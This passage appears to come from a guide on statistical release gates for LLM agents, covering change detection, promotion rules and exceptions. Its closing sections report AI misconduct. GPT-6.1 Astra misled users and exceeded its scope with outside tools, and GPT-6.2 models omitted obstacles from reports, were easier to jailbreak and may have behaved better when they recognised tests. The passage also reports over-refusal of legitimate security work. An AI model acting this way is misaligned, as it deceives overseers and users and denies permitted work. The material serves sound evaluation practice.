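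More recent researchers have watched for changes continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest first tokens in the reply. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods:

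$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens. They flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable since anyone can download a fixed copy. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers they contacted, wouldn't discuss details, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

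The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the serving system, and some of the changes may have been harmless. In one case, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system divides text into tokens.

Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using only the model's ordinary output. They search for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it return only one of them. An unchanged model would return the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, so they use up to five prompts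 and count a change only if it lasts at least four days.

They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found changes in eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The later study covered cheap endpoints and used a different test, so the higher rate doesn't show that silent changes are becoming more common. At least one of the changes was a switch to a different model. On January 29 the provider Together AI redirected requests for an old 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters, and announced this in its changelog.

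The shop's risk depends a lot on the provider. A daily check of this kind costs well under a dollar per endpoint per year, but it only shows that something has changed. The team would then have to rerun its safety cases to find out whether the change matters.

### When the old version is gone

A swap test requires the old component, and the team may not be able to get back the old version of a hosted model. *Test Before You Deploy* points out that providers rarely expose version identifiers. Different behaviour could then come from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or chance, and the team can't swap the first three separately. If the model has no fixed version, the team can only compare results from different dates and must treat everything the provider changed between them as one component.

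Redirects are worse, because the test still runs. A team that requested the old Mistral model after January 29 would have received the new one under the old name, and its grid would have compared the wrong models. If the team had first run a few stored prompts with known answers, it would probably have noticed the switch.

If the provider has retired the old model, the shop can still fill the bottom row of its grid, with 130 failures for the old prompt and 200 for the new one. It may also have version 7's stored transcripts, which it can rescore. But it can't run the old model with the new prompt, so it can't calculate the interaction. The interaction would be 70 if that combination would have failed 120 times, and zero if it would have failed 190 times.

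This matters less for the release than for the explanation. The shop can't return to the old model, and the bottom row already shows that the old prompt works much better with the new model. If the shop wants the full explanation, it should run the old model with the new prompt before the old model's retirement date. Providers don't always give much notice, so that combination is worth running whenever a candidate changes both the model and the prompt.

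## What rule should decide promotion, and who may set it aside?

In the shop's swap test, the new model and the new prompt together caused 80 extra failures in 4,000 runs, a drop of two points. If the team had also set its margin at two points, whether version 8 can go out would depend on exactly how the team worded its rule, because a measured drop of two points could easily come from a true drop of one point or three.

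### Three rules and two results

The team has a 95% interval for the drop, and there are three sensible ways to compare it with the margin:

- The any-loss rule blocks the candidate if the whole interval lies above zero, which means the tests have shown that the candidate is worse.
- The large-loss rule blocks the candidate only if the whole interval lies above two points, which means the tests have shown that it is worse by more than the margin.
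- The non-inferiority rule, which gets its name from drug trials, promotes the candidate only if the whole interval lies below two points, which means the tests have shown that any loss is within the margin.

The rules can disagree about the same result.

| Result | Any-loss rule | Large-loss rule | Non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of 2.0 points, interval 0.6 to 3.4 | block | promote | block |
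| Drop of 1.0 point, interval −0.5 to 2.5 | promote | promote | block |

The two-point drop is close to version 8's result, which had an interval of about 0.75 to 3.5 points. The candidate is very probably worse than the production version, which is enough for the any-loss rule to block it. The large-loss rule lets it through because the true drop could be as small as 0.6 points, while the non-inferiority rule blocks it because the drop could be as large as 3.4.

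The one-point drop could be due to chance, so the any-loss rule promotes that candidate. The non-inferiority rule still blocks it because the data are also consistent with a true drop of 2.5 points.

The large-loss rule promotes both candidates, and it is hard to defend for safety. With 400 cases, it would release about seven out of eight candidates that were truly three points worse, even though the team had decided it could accept a loss of at most two points.

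### Who has to prove what

The any-loss and large-loss rules require anyone who wants to stop a release to prove that the candidate is worse, while the non-inferiority rule requires anyone who wants to release it to prove that it is close enough. A small test rarely proves either, so the candidate is usually released under the first two rules and blocked under the third.

The table shows how this works if cases are independent and 5.5% of them flip between versions, as they did in the shop's original comparison.

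| Test cases | Any-loss rule blocks | Large-loss rule blocks | Non-inferiority rule promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | drops above 3.2 points | drops above 5.2 points | only gains above 1.2 points |
| 400 | drops above 2.3 points | drops above 4.3 points | only gains above 0.3 points |
| 1,600 | drops above 1.1 points | drops above 3.1 points | drops below 0.9 points, and gains |
| 4,000 | drops above 0.7 points | drops above 2.7 points | drops below 1.3 points, and gains |

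With 400 cases, the non-inferiority rule would block a candidate that scored exactly the same as version 7. To give an equally safe candidate an 80% chance of promotion, the shop would need about 1,080 cases. The extra testing is a burden, but the rule gives developers a reason to do it. The any-loss rule encourages less testing, because a developer who wanted version 8 out by Thursday could cut the suite to 200 cases, and a measured drop of three points would then not block promotion.

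With a very large suite, the any-loss rule can instead be too sensitive. With 100,000 cases, it would block a candidate for a drop of about 0.15 points, which the team may not care about.

A block under the non-inferiority rule often means only that the team doesn't have enough data yet. If the measured drop stayed at one point with 2.25 times as many cases, the interval would shrink to about 0 to 2 points, and with a few more cases the candidate would pass. More cases wouldn't help the candidate with the two-point drop unless the measured drop got smaller. The team should decide in advance how many cases it is willing to run, because a developer who can keep adding cases until the result looks good will sometimes get a pass by luck.

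Microsoft's sample gate is simpler than all three rules. It compares the measured drop with the margin and does not use the interval. With 400 cases and a true drop of three points, the gate would release the candidate about one time in five, because the measured drop would be two points or less that often.

For safety, the non-inferiority rule seems the best default, since customers are the ones harmed if the team guesses wrong. But it won't work for every small category. In a category of 50 cases, the interval would extend about 6.5 points on either side, so almost no candidate could pass with a two-point margin. The shop could apply the rule to the whole suite and to its few critical categories, but it would have to write many more cases for those categories.

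### Small losses that add up

Suppose five successive releases each lose 1.9 points. Each loss is within the two-point margin, but together they lower the pass rate from 97% to 87.5% and raise the number of failures in the shop's suite from 12 to 50. Statisticians who design drug trials call this gradual decline biocreep, which happens when a new drug that is slightly worse than the last one becomes the standard for the next.

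The non-inferiority rule slows the decline in the pass rate but doesn't stop it. With 4,000 cases, five successive releases that each lost 1.2 points would all meet the rule, and the pass rate would fall 6 points to 91%.

A fixed floor stops this gradual decline. If no version may score below 95%, the first of the five releases passes at 95.1% and the second fails at 93.2%. The team could also compare each candidate with both the latest version and a fixed reference, such as version 7. The second release would be 3.8 points below version 7, so it would fail that comparison too.

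A floor isn't enough by itself, because teams tend to set it well below what the agent normally achieves. Maiorano set the marketing assistant's floor for task success at 80%, although the assistant had reached 92% to 95% in earlier tests. The low floor left room for harder test cases and avoided false alarms in 38 runs, but it would also have let task success fall 12 points in a single release. The safety floor was 95%, which Maiorano describes as near-zero tolerance with some room for borderline requests. In the shop's suite, the same floor would allow 20 failures, which is too many if any of them could send money to a stranger.

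The burden of proof also matters for floors. Version 7, which customers are using now, scored 97% on 400 cases, with a Wilson interval of about 94.8% to 98.3%. The shop therefore can't quite show that the version's true pass rate is above 95%. It could show this with about 460 cases at the same pass rate.

### Failures that get no margin

A two-point margin is too loose for the worst failures. At 2,000 conversations a day, a two-point rise in leaks of medical details would mean 40 more leaks a day if live conversations resembled the test cases. The usual rule for harms like this is zero tolerance, meaning one confirmed failure blocks the candidate regardless of the interval.

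A reported leak should block a release only after a person has read and confirmed it. If E2 wrongly fails 1% of harmless transcripts, it will report about four failures in 400 cases even for a perfect agent, and a gate that counted those would almost never promote anything. The person who confirms leaks shouldn't be the developer waiting to ship.

A zero-tolerance rule is also easier to pass when the test is small. A candidate that leaks data in one conversation out of 2,000 has an 82% chance of getting through 400 cases without a leak, but a 14% chance of getting through 4,000. The team needs to fix the number of cases along with the rule, because otherwise the easiest way to meet the standard is to run fewer cases.

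The production version may fail the same case. If version 7 leaks the same medical details, neither blocking version 8 nor rolling back protects anyone. The shop would have to remove the agent's access to medical records until it had a version that didn't leak them.

### When blocking a version does harm

Blocking a candidate keeps the production version and its faults in use. Suppose version 7 of a shop's agent sends a customer's address to the wrong person once in 1,000 conversations. Version 8 fixes this but pays one extra wrongful refund in 1,000 conversations. If the gate holds version 8 back for two weeks because of the refunds, and the agent handles 28,000 conversations in that time, version 7 will send out another 28 addresses. This is worse than paying 28 wrongful refunds, because the shop can absorb the cost of the refunds but can't undo the disclosures.

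The difference in safety between versions can be large. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A gate that blocked GPT-6 Astra over a small loss on another measure would have kept users on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much worse on this test. Sol's production safeguards would have prevented some of that harm, but the figures don't show how much.

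A candidate's safety gains should count, but this creates a loophole, since every team can name something its candidate does better. Counting only safety gains would help, because faster answers or better prose then couldn't offset wrongful refunds. Requiring the team to prove a gain to the same standard as the absence of a loss would also help.

Often the shop doesn't have to choose between keeping version 7 as it is and releasing version 8 to everyone. If the fix for the address leak is a change to one tool, the shop can add it to version 7, test the result and release it while version 8 waits. If the fix comes from the new model and can't be separated from it, the shop might release version 8 to a few customers and have a person approve every refund.

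### After a block

The shop keeps version 7 in production, which is usually easy because nobody has replaced it yet. But if the provider is about to retire version 7's model, the shop must choose between version 8, another model and turning off part of the agent. A team should check for an upcoming retirement when it plans the upgrade, before the gate can block it.

Next, the team determines whether the evaluator, chance or a component of the agent caused the drop. If a component did, the team reverts or repairs it. In the shop's swap test, restoring the old prompt removed 70 of the 80 extra failures. Writing a better prompt might keep the new one's intended benefit, but it needs more testing.

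The repaired candidate then needs to be tested on cases that nobody used while repairing it. A developer who has read the 24 failed transcripts can easily write a prompt that passes all 24 cases. For instance, a line telling the agent to ignore notes from managers would fix the $180 refund but do nothing about a note that claims to come from the bank. The old failures belong in the suite from now on, to catch the same fault if it returns, but passing them isn't evidence that the repair works in general.

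Maiorano's gate sends held and rejected builds back into the process that writes new test scenarios, so the suite grows after each failure. Maiorano also warns that scenarios that fit what the system already answers well can hide real regressions. A team could guard against this by having someone other than the prompt's author write the new cases and by keeping some of them secret until the final test.

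Fresh cases also limit the effect of retries. If an unacceptable candidate has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that makes five trivial edits and tests each one independently has a $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ chance of at least one pass. The team should log every attempt, including failures, and after several attempts it should ask for stronger evidence than one pass.

### Changing the test after a failure

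A team can also get a candidate through the gate without changing the agent at all. The shop has several ways to do this:

- Version 8 scores 94% under E2 and 95% under E1, so switching back to E1 would lift it to a floor of 95%.
- Under either evaluator, version 8 has eight more failures than version 7. If the team took version 8's result from E1 and version 7's from E2, the difference would be only four failures, and the drop would shrink from two points to one.
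- If the team removed ten of version 8's 24 failed cases as unrealistic, its pass rate would rise to 96.4%.
- If version 6 had failed 30 cases, making it the baseline would turn the regression into an improvement.

Each of these changes could have an honest reason. E2 may be wrong about some refunds, and some test cases may be unrealistic. But the team looked for these problems only after the candidate failed.

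A team can correct test cases without bypassing the gate if it applies every correction to both versions. If it removes ten unrealistic cases from version 8's results, it must remove them from version 7's too. Removing cases that only version 8 failed needs extra scrutiny because it always helps version 8. Someone without a stake in the launch should approve each change, ideally without seeing which version it helps, and the release record should show the scores before and after the change.

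The change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card, the document in which OpenAI publishes the model's safety results, gives an example of the right way to change a test (OpenAI, 2026). On September 22, 2026, OpenAI noted there that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. The same appendix introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so readers could compare the models on the same tests. On the same day, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, and it recorded the correction too.

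A floor also depends on the evaluator. If the shop adopts E2 as the better evaluator, a 95% floor becomes stricter than it was under E1. The team can rescore stored transcripts and set a new floor, but it should do so before it knows whether the next candidate will pass.

### Who may grant an exception

Even a good rule will sometimes block a version that the organization should release, so someone must be able to set the rule aside, and it matters who. Maiorano's gate sends doubtful builds to the engineering team, which understands the failures best but also has the most to gain from a release.

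It makes sense to let many people stop a release but very few approve one that the gate has blocked. Any tester or reviewer with a specific concern could put version 8 on hold, in line with OpenAI's 2025 commitment to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. To release version 8 despite the gate, the shop would need approval from one named person who is accountable for wrongful refunds but not for the launch date, perhaps the head of payments.

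Whoever grants the exception should put it in writing. For version 8, they might record that the candidate lost two points against a margin of two, that the interval reached 3.5 points, and that most of the extra failures concerned wording. They might require a person to approve refunds above $50 and set an end date for the exception, after which the shop goes back to version 7 unless version 8 has passed. They would also name the owner, so that a customer-service manager who sees wrongful refunds rising knows whom to call.

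An exception without an end date becomes the new baseline. The next candidate would then only need to score within two points of a version that never passed, and small losses would accumulate again. The team should keep comparing candidates with version 7 until version 8 passes.

The team should also count its exceptions. If the head of payments overrules half of all blocks and no harm follows, the margin is probably too narrow or the evaluator too strict, and the team should fix the rule. If harm does follow, the exceptions are too easy to get. Zero-tolerance failures shouldn't have an exception process, because a team under pressure would use it.

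### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company had planned to release it in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up or cut corners. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it sometimes carried on with a task without asking, even using outside tools and services when that was risky. Rai cites a Wall Street Journal report that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

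Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between these faults and laziness. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, she says that a model should stay within its scope but also keep working "even when it hits friction". An agent that gives up at the first obstacle will almost never exceed its authority, so a gate that tested only for scope would favour the laziest model. But training an agent to get past obstacles may lead it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. A release gate therefore has to measure both adherence to scope and persistence, and the team has to decide beforehand how much of one it would trade for the other.

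Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a floor, while the comparison with its predecessor sounds like a margin. The statement includes no numbers for either. GPT-6 Astra had set a high baseline on scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse than its predecessor and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is good evidence that a developer can hold back a more capable model because of a safety regression, even close to launch, but weaker evidence about the rule, because outsiders can't check how far the model fell short.

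After the block, OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in use. Digital Trends reports that the company was investigating the causes and hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later models. OpenAI still went ahead with other 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published October 26, covers Terra, and its list of tests includes respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

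OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Digital Trends reports that, according to OpenAI, the pause was separate from the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, also had safety regressions, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, or talk into breaking their rules. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse.

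Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the repair's stricter limits on cybersecurity requests hinder some legitimate research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. When OpenAI released the models, it was still investigating why they left out obstacles.

A rule that blocks promotion for a loss on any single test would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming its regressions were larger than chance would produce. One of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra was that it misled users about its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions from its reports resemble that fault. OpenAI could defend the different decisions if GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions were much rarer or less serious, but it would need to run both models on the same test to show this.

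The system card at least records the regressions, so users can see what the company accepted. But thezvi would like more curiosity about why scores fell, and points to another problem with relying on them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its true regressions could be larger than the measured ones, and a margin on the measured drop wouldn't catch the difference.
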